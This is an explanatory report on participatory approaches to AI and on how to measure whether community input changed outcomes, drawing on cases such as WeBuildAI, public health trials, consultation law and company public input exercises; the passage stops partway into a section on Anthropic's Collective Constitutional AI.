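Feminicide is the killing of women and girls because of their gender. Many countries keep poor official records of it, so activists read the news every day and enter each case in a database. The Data Against Feminicide project began in about 2019 to help them. Its founders were Helena Suárez Val, who was already recording cases in Uruguay; Silvana Fumega, a specialist in open data; and Catherine D'Ignazio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

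The work started from a problem the activists already had. Ordinary news alerts sent them many irrelevant articles, and reading about killings for hours was exhausting. The project built an email service that ranks articles by how likely they are to describe a feminicide, and a browser extension that highlights details such as names and places. The activists kept their own databases and decided which deaths to include.

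Working with activists changed the models as well as the user interface, which was rare among the 80 AI projects counted earlier. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes work with American groups that record different kinds of killing. A group that tracks Black women killed by police needs different articles from one that tracks missing and murdered Indigenous women. A single model trained on the most common cases would serve both badly, so the team designed models around each group's concerns.

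The researchers tested how well the models picked out relevant articles and asked activists to judge the results. It is harder to tell whether the databases became more complete, since nobody has a full count of feminicides to check them against. The tools can also only find deaths that a newspaper has reported.

### Voting on where the food goes

The most detailed experiment in sharing control over an algorithm took place in Pittsburgh. 412 Food Rescue, a charity, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to organizations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers decide who gets each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100. They often chose whatever was convenient, so 20 percent of the organizations got 70 percent of the donations.

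The charity wanted an algorithm that would save time and spread the food more evenly. It had already worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, and one of its staff co-wrote their earlier study of what people thought was fair, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo). The charity's two goals could conflict. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient may not be the neediest.

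In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved settle that trade-off. They recruited 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organizations, volunteers and donors. Over a year, each could attend four or five individual sessions, and some also came to a workshop. Fifteen completed every session, and the other eight dropped out after the first or second because their jobs or schedules changed.

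The method had five steps.

1. *Choosing the factors.* The researchers took the considerations people had mentioned most in interviews and kept those with reliable data. They ended up with eight, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighborhood and the time since its last donation.

2. *Learning each person's preferences.* Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get the donation. From these choices a program estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor.

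3. *Writing rules by hand.* Participants could also assign points to the factors directly, for example 20 points for a very poor neighborhood.

4. *Picking a model.* The researchers showed the fifteen who stayed how their trained model and their handwritten rules would decide the same cases. Ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rules.

5. *Voting.* For each new donation, all 23 models ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings into one list.

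The second step relies on a simple piece of statistics. The program gives each recipient a score, which is the sum of its factors multiplied by that person's weights. It also assumes that people are a little inconsistent, so it adds random noise to each score. In the version that Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, teaches, the chance that someone picks recipient A over recipient B is

P(A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

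where Φ is the standard normal curve's cumulative probability. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If A is ahead by one point, it is about 84 percent. The program looks for the weights that best explain the choices the person actually made. On 50 fresh pairs, the trained models agreed with their owners between 56 and 94 percent of the time.

Participants judged the models on more than accuracy. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry preferred the rules he had written himself, which matched 76 percent of his answers, to a trained model that matched 90 percent. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case choices.

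The final step uses the *Borda count*. With three possible recipients, a model gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. The groups did not have equal votes. Participants themselves were asked how to divide the influence, and the researchers used their average answer:

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
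| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

Suppose the staff models, with 46 votes, rank a shelter first, a pantry second and an after-school program third. The models of recipients and donors, with 35 votes between them, rank them in the opposite order. Volunteers, with 19 votes, rank the pantry first and the shelter second. Each vote gives two points to the first choice and one to the second, so the shelter scores 111, the pantry 119 and the after-school program 70. The pantry wins despite having the fewest first-choice votes, because no group ranks it last.

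A dispatcher then sees the top twelve organizations and how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice. So the participants had a large say in the recommendations, but the charity kept the decision. Its three staff members also each had about five times the voting power of a recipient organization. Nearly everyone thought staff should have the most power, since they knew the whole operation.

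The people who ate the food had no vote because the charity didn't have their contact details and the researchers thought most would know too little about how food rescue worked. Staff at the recipient organizations stood in for them, including one from an animal shelter. The eight people who left early still had votes, cast by models trained on what they had said in about an hour.

### A fairer distribution, on paper

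Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated between March and August 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
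| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor neighborhoods and slightly shortened the trips. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the kinds of food each organization accepted, but not for organizations that turn down a delivery because their fridge is full or don't answer the dispatcher's call.

The process also changed what the staff believed. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but several volunteers gave recipients' needs just as much weight. One employee concluded that the charity had mostly been hearing from people who complained. Staff also found that they disagreed about whether to favor large or medium-sized organizations. The charity could have learned this from good interviews, but the models made it hard to overlook.

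All the participants who gave final interviews said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food.

### What the charity kept

The researchers planned to run the system on live donations next, but there is little sign that the voting was ever used on them. Procaccia, who worked on the project, was still presenting results from the historical data when he taught it in spring 2026.

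The charity now uses a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* traces it to research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study. The tool removes organizations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves others up the list if they are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. Food Rescue Hero, which runs the software for charities in many cities, doesn't mention any voting by models of individual people.

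Poverty is also no longer a factor, at least for now. All four groups in the study wanted to favor poorer areas, and the later research identified local data on food insecurity that could have been used for this. Food Rescue Hero left it out because the data isn't available everywhere its partners work. That is a practical reason, and a tool for many cities can't easily follow the wishes of 23 people in one, but a later technical decision still removed a value the participants agreed on. The organization did ask dispatch teams for feedback after launch.

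Even the simpler tool may have helped. Ridge reports in *People over algorithms* that the organizations in the bottom quarter for donations now receive twice as many as before it launched. Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and gives no comparison group. Some organizations rank at the bottom only because of a few quiet months and would have risen anyway, and overall growth in donations would raise the numbers for every organization. But doubling is a large change, and these explanations may not account for all of it.

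The university and the charity have kept working together since the voting ended. In *RescueLens*, Raman, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a language-model tool that sorts volunteers' comments by problem, such as a closed pantry or wrong directions, and that the charity has used since May 2025. To design it, the researchers interviewed three of the charity's organizers for half an hour each. This is probably a sensible way to build a tool for staff, but it involved less shared decision-making than WeBuildAI, even though the partnership is now older and appears to be going well.

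### Failures that nobody writes up

These four projects are well known partly because they worked. Partnerships that collapse rarely lead to a paper, since the researchers may have no results and the community has no reason to write one. Published cases can therefore make success look much more common than it is. Suppose that 30 of 100 partnerships succeed, and that teams publish 20 of the successes but only 7 of the 70 failures. Successes would then make up 74 percent of the published cases.

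Kim and colleagues cite Lin and others (2024), who found that partnerships using AI for social causes often fail to meet the community partner's needs. Funding runs short, or the partner expects more of AI than it can deliver. Lin and others suggest letting the community lead early in the project, when it can still decide that it needs something else.

Published papers can also leave it unclear whether a project succeeded or failed. The 2019 paper on WeBuildAI gives the impression that a community had built the system and a charity was about to adopt it. The later history is in the charity's web pages about software features. Nobody has followed up on most of the published cases.

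### Compared with what?

Even when a project succeeds, the partnership may not be the reason. Lee and colleagues compared their algorithm with human dispatchers, which is the right test of whether the charity should change its practice. To learn what the participation added, they would also have needed to compare it with an algorithm they had designed alone.

Such an algorithm might well have spread the food evenly too. When the researchers had a computer choose recipients at random, the Gini index fell to 32, a more equal distribution than under the participants' algorithm. Most of the gain in equality therefore came from no longer sending food to whoever was convenient. Unlike random choice, however, the participants' algorithm favored poor neighborhoods.

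Other food charities have improved their systems without stakeholder votes. In Indiana, a program called Food Drop redirects truckloads of food that stores have rejected. In *Automating Food Drop*, Mertzanidis, Psomas (who had also worked on WeBuildAI) and Verma (2024) chose the rule for matching drivers with food banks themselves. The system finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has received less food per person served. In simulations for Indiana, this nearly equalized the food per person, and drivers traveled 12 percent farther than their best route. Researchers also redesigned the matching system at Feeding America, a national network of food banks. Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) reports that the new system sent more food to smaller food banks and reduced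 waste.

These programs differ too much from the one in Pittsburgh for a fair comparison, but they do suggest that competent researchers working with a cooperative charity can achieve a more even distribution on their own. The programs can't show how many extra miles are worth traveling to serve a poorer neighborhood, which the participants in Pittsburgh decided.

The language projects raise the same problem. Meta announced in 2022 that one of its models could translate 55 African languages, more than Masakhane's first benchmarks covered. Companies might have achieved this without any community's help, or Masakhane's datasets and researchers might have contributed. The comparison matters less for Te Hiku, because its aim was for Māori to control the technology, and a company with a better speech recognizer would not have achieved that.

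### Controlled evidence from public health

Health researchers have worked with communities for much longer, and they have run trials. In *community-based participatory research*, residents and researchers share decisions about a study, often starting with the choice of question. Jagosh and colleagues (2012), in *Uncovering the Benefits of Participatory Research*, examined 23 such partnerships in health. They found that shared control tended to make studies fit local life better, helped with recruitment, and sometimes led to work that continued after the funding ended. But they relied on accounts mostly by people who had taken part in the partnerships, so this evidence has the same weakness as the AI cases.

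O'Mara-Eves and colleagues (2015) combined results from 131 studies in *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups*. This larger review is more rigorous about outcomes but looser about what counts as participation. Programs that engaged the community improved health behaviors, such as diet and exercise, by about 0.33 standard deviations, so the average person in a program did better than roughly 63 percent of the comparison group. The effect on health itself was about half as large, at 0.16 standard deviations.

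The review can't show that sharing power works better than consulting people. Many of the programs engaged residents as peer educators, which is useful work but gives them little control over the program. The comparison groups usually didn't get the program, so the studies can't separate the benefit of engagement from the benefit of other things the program offered, such as free exercise classes. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues also found too little evidence to say whether any one model of engagement worked better than another, and little evidence on long-term results.

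The strongest trials come from rural areas of Bangladesh, India, Malawi and Nepal. Women met regularly with a facilitator, chose which problems of pregnancy and birth to tackle, planned and carried out solutions, and reviewed the results. *Women's groups practising participatory learning and action* (Prost and colleagues, 2013) combined seven randomized trials covering 119,428 births. The odds that a newborn would die were 23 percent lower in areas with the groups. In several trials the comparison areas received the same improvements to health services, so the groups themselves probably made the difference. Results varied widely between trials. The reduction was largest, at 33 percent, where at least 30 percent of pregnant women joined.

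This is good evidence that people who define their own problem can achieve something outsiders had not. It applies best to projects like Te Hiku's, where the community also does the work. The women's groups could act on most of their decisions directly, for instance by saving money for transport to a hospital or preparing clean birth kits. Applicants for public housing, by contrast, have to persuade or oblige a department to correct a scoring tool, and no trial has tested how often that works.

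The women's groups may also have worked mainly because a large part of the community took part, learned and talked to neighbors. If so, a panel of twelve applicants can't expect the same effect, however much authority it has. Its value would have to come from better decisions about the tool, which the health trials didn't measure.

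## How can anyone tell whether community voice changed the outcome?

The researchers who ran the women's groups could compare areas with and without them. A housing department that builds one tool for one city has no such comparison, because nobody can see the tool it would have built without consulting applicants. This is the main difficulty in measuring *influence*, the difference between what an organization decided and what it would have decided without the community's input. If the department would have built the same tool anyway, the applicants had no influence, even if the tool does everything they asked for.

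Political scientists have the same difficulty judging the influence of citizens' panels. *The Influence of Minipublics on Public Decisions* (Niessen, 2023) summarizes one definition, which treats a panel's influence as the preferences that result over time when its recommendations interact with politicians' own preferences. To apply this definition, an evaluator has to know what the politicians wanted before the panel met, and reports on consultations rarely include that.

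An evaluator can often estimate, though not observe, how a project would have turned out without community input. An organization with money to spare could have a second team finish the design without seeing that input, then compare the two versions. A city with many similar small projects could choose by lottery which ones to consult people about, then compare the results. For most AI systems, though, the only realistic comparison is with a plan dated before the consultation.

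### Evidence from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | In the housing case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance counts | The department interviewed fifteen tenants | Whether anyone used what they said |
| Satisfaction | Most tenants felt heard | Whether being heard changed anything |
| Published replies | A page lists each request, the decision and the reason | Whether the department had decided before it asked |
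| Traced changes | Records link a request to a new scoring rule | Whether the department would have made the change anyway |
| Comparison with an earlier plan | The rule is missing from a plan dated before the interviews | Whether something else prompted the change, and whether it will last |
| Survival through later releases | The rule still works after several updates | Whether it was the change applicants most wanted |

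The last three kinds of evidence are strongest together. For example, a rule that lasts ten years is not evidence of community influence if the department had always intended to adopt it.

Organizations rely on attendance counts partly because they are easy to collect. Van Geuns notes that people count how many stakeholders an organization consulted and how many forums it held, but not whether any policy changed as a result.

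AI also makes it easier for organizations to produce a convincing record of participation. Learning for Sustainability's *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation* points out that AI can transcribe a discussion, sort the comments into themes and draft a report in minutes. This has benefits, such as sparing people a hundred-page consultation document. But the polished report can't show whether participants helped define the problem or only commented on someone else's definition.

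### Why satisfaction isn't enough

The experiments on voice and fairness showed that people can value being heard even when it changes nothing, so participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that they influenced the outcome. A good evaluation assesses satisfaction and influence separately.

Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer published a widely used set of criteria in 2000, after reviewing research on what makes public participation succeed. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises*, describe the nine criteria in two groups. Five concern whether participants are likely to accept the exercise as fair:

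- *Representativeness*: participants are a broad sample of the affected public.
- *Independence*: the organizers run the exercise without bias.
- *Early involvement*: people take part as soon as the decision involves value judgments.
- *Influence*: the results have a genuine impact on policy.
- *Transparency*: the public can see how officials make the decision.

The other four concern how well the organizers run the exercise. Participants need adequate resources, such as time and information, and a clearly defined task. The exercise should have a suitable structure for reaching and displaying decisions, and it should be worth its cost.

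Only one of the nine criteria, influence, concerns the effect on policy, so a department could do well on the other eight and still build exactly the tool it had planned.

Rowe and colleagues tested eight of the criteria, all but cost, on *GM Nation?*, a debate the British government sponsored in 2003 before deciding whether to allow genetically modified crops to be grown commercially. About 1,000 people attended the six main meetings, and 620 filled in a short questionnaire on the day:

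| What participants thought | Share |
|---|---|
| The event allowed them to have their say | 78% |
| They were clear about what they were supposed to do | 71% |
| The event came too late to influence policy | 80% |
| The government would take the feedback seriously | 16% |

An organizer who asked only the first two questions could have reported a great success.

The researchers also found that answers about influence, timing and hidden agendas tended to go together, while answers about having a say, clear tasks, time and information formed a separate group. So people's opinions of how well the meeting ran were a poor guide to whether they expected it to matter.

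These answers measure what people expected on the day, not what the government later did. The people who came were also unusually educated, with about two thirds holding a degree, compared with roughly a fifth of British adults. Still, the questionnaire shows how little an evaluator learns from asking whether people felt heard.

### Whether the decision was still open

A published reply to each request is better evidence, because it shows what the organization decided and why. But an organization can write a thoughtful reply to people it never had any intention of following. English judges have had to work out how to tell, and their test is known as the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. When a public body consults, it must:

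1. consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
2. give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals and respond intelligently
3. allow enough time for them to do so
4. take their responses into account conscientiously before it decides

A proposal is at a *formative stage* if the body could still change its mind, even if it already prefers one option. Dates are therefore useful evidence. If the housing department signed a five-year contract for a scoring tool in March and asked applicants in April whether to use one, it would struggle to argue that the question was open.

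*Conscientious consideration* requires decision-makers to know what the public said. If staff send the housing director a summary that omits the main objection, the director can't have considered it. An evaluator can check this by comparing the original comments with the summary the director received.

The UK Supreme Court applied the principles in 2014 to Haringey, another London borough. The council had asked residents about a plan to reduce council tax relief for people on low incomes after central government cut its funding. The court ruled that the consultation was unfair because the council had implied there was no other way to cover the shortfall. It had not mentioned that it could raise council tax, cut services or use its reserves. A department would make a similar omission if it asked applicants to choose among three scoring formulas without mentioning that it could keep the existing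 waiting list, which may be the option some of them want most.

The principles don't require a public body to agree with anyone, so a council can consider every objection carefully and then reject them all. They apply only to public bodies that have to consult or choose to, so they don't cover an ordinary company designing a product. Winning in court may not change much, since the Supreme Court did not make Haringey consult again.

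Since 2015, judges in England and Wales have normally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that a lawful process would have led to much the same outcome. Evaluators of influence also ask whether the outcome would have been different, but in court the answer can help the public body. If it can show that residents' views would have made no difference, it will usually keep its decision.

Breaking the principles is good evidence that a consultation was token. Following them shows only that people had a chance to influence the decision, so an evaluator still has to find out whether they did.

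### What happened to 555 Spanish proposals

The next step is to trace what happened to each request. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Font, Smith and colleagues did this for 39 participatory processes run by Spanish local governments, including participatory budgets, strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations. None was about AI, but the method would work for any project that produces a list of requests.

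The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each process and traced them through official records, media reports, participants' blogs and 162 interviews. They left out proposals on which key informants seriously contradicted each other. They counted a proposal as adopted only if there was evidence that the local government had acted on it, not just agreed to it.

The researchers had reliable information on the fate of 555 proposals:

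- Local governments adopted 36.2 percent in full.
- They altered or only partly carried out about 32 percent.
- They dropped about 32 percent.

The middle group contains very different cases. Font and colleagues mention a facility that a town built in a different area from the one participants had suggested, and an activity proposed for weekdays that the town ran only on weekends. A department that counts such altered proposals as "adopted" could double its apparent success rate.

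These figures contradict the common suspicion that governments ignore whatever the public proposes, but governments were selective. A proposal that politicians and civil servants both fully supported had a 46 percent chance of full adoption, compared with 17 percent for one without that support. Cheap proposals did better than expensive ones (49 percent against 24), and those that fitted existing practice did better than those that challenged it (42 against 26). Font and colleagues conclude that many successful proposals would probably have gone ahead even if no participant had asked for them.

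That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The researchers collected their information several years after the processes, so participants may have persuaded some officials who supported a proposal. The overall adoption rate may also be too high, since badly run processes often leave no records and many informants worked for local government.

The study measures what happened to proposals, but estimating their influence would also require knowing what each local government planned to do before the public made its suggestions.

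### Comparing positions before and after

Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts designed the *sequential impact matrix* to assess whether the public's recommendations influenced policy. An evaluator first collects documents that show what decision-makers wanted before the public made its recommendations. The evaluator then compares each recommendation with those earlier positions and with the policy that followed.

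Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, applied the matrix to a panel on transport in Brussels. In October and November 2017, 40 randomly selected residents met for four days and produced 74 ideas for the region's ten-year mobility plan. Vrydagh took the decision-makers' earlier positions from the regional government's 2014 coalition agreement and the transport minister's party manifesto. This is how the ideas fared in the first version of the plan:

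| The idea's relation to earlier positions | Ideas | Adopted in full | Adopted in part | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous*: they already wanted it | 31 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| *Enriching*: it added to something they wanted | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| *Innovating*: it was new | 30 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| *Shifting*: it would radically change their course | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Inhibiting*: it would make them abandon a plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

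The panel's apparent success depends heavily on what an evaluator counts. The plan contained something resembling 48 of the 74 ideas (65 percent) and 32 of them in full (43 percent). Only 7 (9.5 percent) were both fully adopted and new to the decision-makers.

The difference between full and partial adoption is worth checking by hand. For example, the panel wanted to replace parking spaces with trees, and the plan mentioned the idea but included no target or means of achieving it. A keyword search would still have counted this as a success.

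Vrydagh then interviewed seven people who had organized the panel or worked on the plan, and they cast doubt on even the seven new ideas. Officials did not recall learning anything from the panel's recommendations, and one told Vrydagh, "content-wise I have discovered nothing". The ideas were new compared with the politicians' published positions, but transport experts in the administration probably knew them already.

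The interviews also revealed an influence that did not show up in the matrix. Some parties were reluctant to restrict cars because they thought most residents opposed it. When a varied group of residents supported reform, the minister could use their recommendations to win over these parties, and the plan passed without fierce opposition. The panel may have contributed few new measures, but it helped to get the whole plan adopted. One interviewee cautioned that public opinion was already moving toward reform.

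Comparing texts can also exaggerate influence. The final plan matched 74 percent of the panel's ideas, up from 65 percent in the first version, but interviewees doubted that the panel had much influence on the later changes. The final plan had a longer section explaining its aims, which gave Vrydagh more text to match with the ideas.

AI teams could avoid some of these problems because they usually have better records than a four-year-old manifesto. A product plan, a contract specification or an early version of the scoring rules can show in detail what the engineers intended. Outsiders seldom see these documents, so the organization should give a dated copy to an independent person before it consults anyone.

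### The Participation Ledger

Even with a good plan to compare against, an evaluator needs a way to connect community requests to changes in the project. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes doing this with a shared digital record called the Participation Ledger.

Each contribution, such as a comment, a data label or a report of harm, gets its own entry. The entry must include:

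- the contributor's role, so that a facilitator speaking for residents doesn't count as a resident
- how the project recruited participants
- what the contributor consented to, and how long the project may keep the material
- what the project paid
- how others may reuse the contribution

When developers change the system, they must record in a log which contributions prompted the change and the exact version of the data, model or rules they altered. They also attach a test that anyone with access can repeat. New entries go at the end of the log, and each contains a digital fingerprint of its contents, so an auditor can detect tampering.

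Mushkani gives the example of a city that uses an AI image generator to discuss designs for a waterfront. Residents notice that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. Developers change the instructions to the generator and write a test with a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the residents helped to define. The first version passes the test, but an update fails it. A community representative can then issue a *capability voucher*, which pauses the image generator until the developers fix it. The people who wrote the test earn credit for catching the fault, and the city could convert that credit into pay.

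The housing department could do the same with the income of people who work irregular shifts. Applicants would describe typical cases, and the department would turn them into twenty invented families with known incomes. It would test every new version of the tool on these families. If the tool got their incomes wrong again, the applicants' panel could pause it before a real family lost its place. The test would also show whether an earlier change was still in place, without relying on the department's memory.

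A link in the ledger is only the developers' account of why they changed something, and Mushkani acknowledges that it doesn't prove causation. Developers could credit residents with a change they had already planned, or leave out an inconvenient request. The ledger therefore works best alongside a dated plan and when a community representative checks and signs the links.

Mushkani also reviewed the documents of four urban AI projects to see how much of this information they already contained. Three partly recorded which contributions had led to which changes, and one did not record this at all. Three did not specify what they paid participants, and all four gave incomplete accounts of participants' roles and what they had consented to. Recruitment was the best documented, with three projects describing it fully and one partly.

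Mushkani had co-written papers on three of the four projects, so these gaps don't reflect a lack of interest in participation. The projects may also have kept better records than they published. But an outsider with only the public documents could not have calculated how much influence participants had.

The ledger remains a specification. Mushkani checked that sample entries fit the proposed format but reports no results from using the ledger on a live public system. The vouchers also work only where an organization has agreed to obey them, so a vendor would have to accept them in its contract.

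### A worked example with 40 requests

One calculation can combine these methods. In this invented example, a panel of applicants gives the housing department 40 requests. The department later announces that it has adopted 24 of them, or 60 percent.

An evaluator compares the list with a plan the department filed before the panel met. The plan already included 15 of the 24 changes, which leaves nine. After the tool's next release, the evaluator finds that the department has reversed three of those nine. Six changes remain, or 15 percent of the original requests.

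Counting requests gives a larger font the same weight as a right of appeal, so the evaluator also needs to know what mattered to applicants. Before the department replied, each panel member divided 100 points among the 40 requests, and the evaluator averaged the results. The top request, with 28 points, was for a caseworker to review a family's file before the tool could move it down the list. The department refused it. The six requests that led to lasting changes averaged one point each, and the other 33 averaged two.

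| | Requests | Share of requests | Importance, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department reports as adopted | 24 | 60% | 42 |
| Not already planned | 9 | 22.5% | 12 |
| Still in place after the next release | 6 | 15% | 6 |

The panel won 15 percent of the changes it asked for, or 6 percent when they are weighted by importance. If the department had instead accepted the caseworker review and refused one of the six minor requests, the count would still be 15 percent, but the weighted figure would rise to 33 percent. Most applicants would surely find that much better.

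Averages can hide requests that matter a great deal to a few people. If 5 percent of applicants each gave 50 points to fixing shift workers' income records, and nobody else gave any, the request would average only 2.5 points. The evaluator should therefore publish the rankings of different groups as well as the average.

The figure of six is also uncertain. Organizations often drop planned changes, and the department might have abandoned five of its fifteen if applicants had not asked for them, which would raise the number due to the panel to 11. But the department's own testers might have suggested two of the six lasting changes a month later, which would reduce it to four. Reporting a range of 4 to 11 requests, or 10 to 27.5 percent, and explaining the assumptions would be more honest.

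For an important change, an evaluator can narrow down the possible causes through *process tracing*, which means working out what evidence we would expect if each rival explanation were true and then checking for it. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* draws on a version of this method that uses probabilities.

Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that the panel did or did not cause a change. If the panel caused it, there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that an internal email mentions the panel's complaint as the reason. If it did not, the chance is perhaps 10 percent. The probability that the panel caused the change, given that such an email exists, is

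(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86 percent

If a thorough search finds no such email, the probability falls to 31 percent. The starting numbers are guesses, but anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can see which guess to challenge.

### Applying the method to Amsterdam

Amsterdam's records on Smart Check, its welfare algorithm, are detailed enough for a rough assessment. The city removed age and some other variables after the Participation Council gave its advice, and age stayed out of the model until the project ended. The council probably deserves credit for this change, but the city began testing the model for bias two months later and might have dropped age anyway. A dated list of the variables the team intended to keep would help show whether the council's advice made the difference.

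The city refused the council's main request, to stop the project, and later ended it for a different reason. An evaluator who counted changes to the model could report real influence, but would report very little if they weighted those changes by what the council wanted most.

### How organizations could game the measure

Any organization that expects an evaluation can try to inflate its score. The housing department could leave popular features out of its plan, then add them when applicants asked. It could propose something outrageous, such as publishing every family's score, so that it could withdraw it in response to public concern. It could also split one easy request into six so that it appeared to grant more requests.

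Earlier documents can expose some of these tricks. If the vendor's contract from the previous year includes a feature missing from the department's plan, the department probably already knew about that feature. Applicants should also write and rank the requests themselves, and an auditor should choose which to trace. AI can help staff sort comments, but Learning for Sustainability sensibly suggests keeping the original material accessible and letting participants revise the categories.

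Participants can game a measure too. If the Participation Ledger's credits are worth money, someone could submit dozens of trivial tests to earn them. Mushkani suggests caps, quality checks, and giving credit only for tests that remain useful over several releases.

More seriously, detailed records could expose participants. A tenant might hesitate to criticize the housing department if it could trace every complaint to a name. Mushkani's design allows pseudonyms and restricted access, though both make it harder for outsiders to verify the evidence. An independent auditor who can see the names but can't share them with the department would be a reasonable compromise.

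### When no change is a good result

Good consultation may confirm a good plan without changing it. If applicants examine the scoring rules and approve them, their measured influence is zero, even though the department has done nothing wrong.

Applicants who hold a veto and choose not to use it have power, even though they haven't influenced the outcome. To detect that power, an evaluator should ask what would have happened if they had said no. A written veto is good evidence that the department would have had to stop, and a past refusal that it obeyed is better evidence. If the fifteen tenants had approved the tool, their approval would have meant much less, because the department could have ignored their objection.

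Some refusals are also justified. The Brussels panel wanted a road toll that only people from outside the region would pay. Officials told Vrydagh that European law ruled this out and that residents' cars were a large part of the traffic problem. The plan included a charge in principle but left open who would pay it. An evaluator who sees a low score should read the reasons for the refusals before condemning the organization.

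A high score isn't always good either. If long-standing residents persuaded the department to push newcomers down the list, they would have had a great deal of influence, but the tool would be less fair.

Communities may also want something other than changes to a product. For example, a count of adopted suggestions would not have measured what Te Hiku Media's work was meant to achieve. Other groups may value learning how a system works, building an organization that can bargain next time, or getting a direct answer. Communities should write down what would count as success before the project begins, and an evaluation should report on those goals as well as the community's influence.

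But an organization shouldn't use those goals to excuse a false claim. If tenants enjoyed the meetings and learned a lot, the department can say so, but to claim that they shaped the tool, it needs evidence that the tool would have been different without them.

### A checklist for outsiders

A journalist, a city council member or an applicant could ask the organization these questions:

1. What did you plan to do before you consulted anyone, and can you prove the date?
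2. Which decisions were still open, and could people reject the whole project?
3. Who wrote the list of requests, and which ones did the affected people rank highest?
4. What did you decide about every request, including those you refused, and why?
5. Which changes were missing from your earlier plan, and what connects them to the people who asked for them?
6. Which of those changes are still in place after later releases, and who checks?
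7. What would you have done if the community had said no?

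## Has public input changed the models of the large AI companies?

Public input has changed some of the written rules that large AI companies use to shape their models, but the known changes are small. Anthropic added at least one principle from a public exercise to the rules for a version of Claude, its commercial model. OpenAI adopted some changes to its rulebook after surveying about 1,000 people. In both cases the company decided which requests to accept, and participants could not stop a model.

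### Why general-purpose models are the hard case

A general-purpose model, or foundation model, has no fixed use, so its developer can't easily list the people it affects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rulebook for its models, applies to a system with hundreds of millions of users. The system also affects people who never use it, such as a tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to draft an eviction notice.

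The questions also tend to be abstract. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) compares two questions a company could put to a high-school teacher. The first is whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The teacher is an expert only on the second, which is what could go wrong with an AI tutor in the teacher's own classroom.

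Models also change faster than most consultations can follow. Participants in OpenAI's survey, published in August 2025, judged answers, some of them from GPT-4o. By January 2026 the company's researchers were using the results to score GPT-5.2. Advice that applies only to one model can be out of date within months.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models have a *participatory ceiling*, a limit on how much power communities can have over a model meant for everyone. They blame it partly on companies, which answer to shareholders and have often denied liability for what customers do with their products. But they argue that a university or an open-source project would face a similar limit, because someone at the center would still have to decide what goes into the shared model.

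### What the companies asked

Three companies have run large public input exercises. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results. Meta held a "community forum" on chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. OpenAI ran a survey, which it described in *Collective alignment* (2025).

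| | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 adults in the United States | Voted on rules for a chatbot and proposed new ones |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Read briefings, discussed them in small groups, and answered a survey before and after |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices |

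Unlike participants in the other two exercises, Meta's could question experts and change their minds after hearing from each other. Most accepted, for example, that a chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations as long as the user knew. But the published results are opinions about broad principles rather than a list of requests, so outsiders can't tell which ones Meta refused. The results also don't show what Meta's models would have been like without the forum. Participants could advise Meta but not overrule it, and they answered the same questions twice only so that the forum could measure how discussion had changed their views.

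### How Anthropic turned votes into a model

Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, its "constitution". The company normally wrote this list itself, but for the experiment it trained one model on its own list and another on a list from the public.

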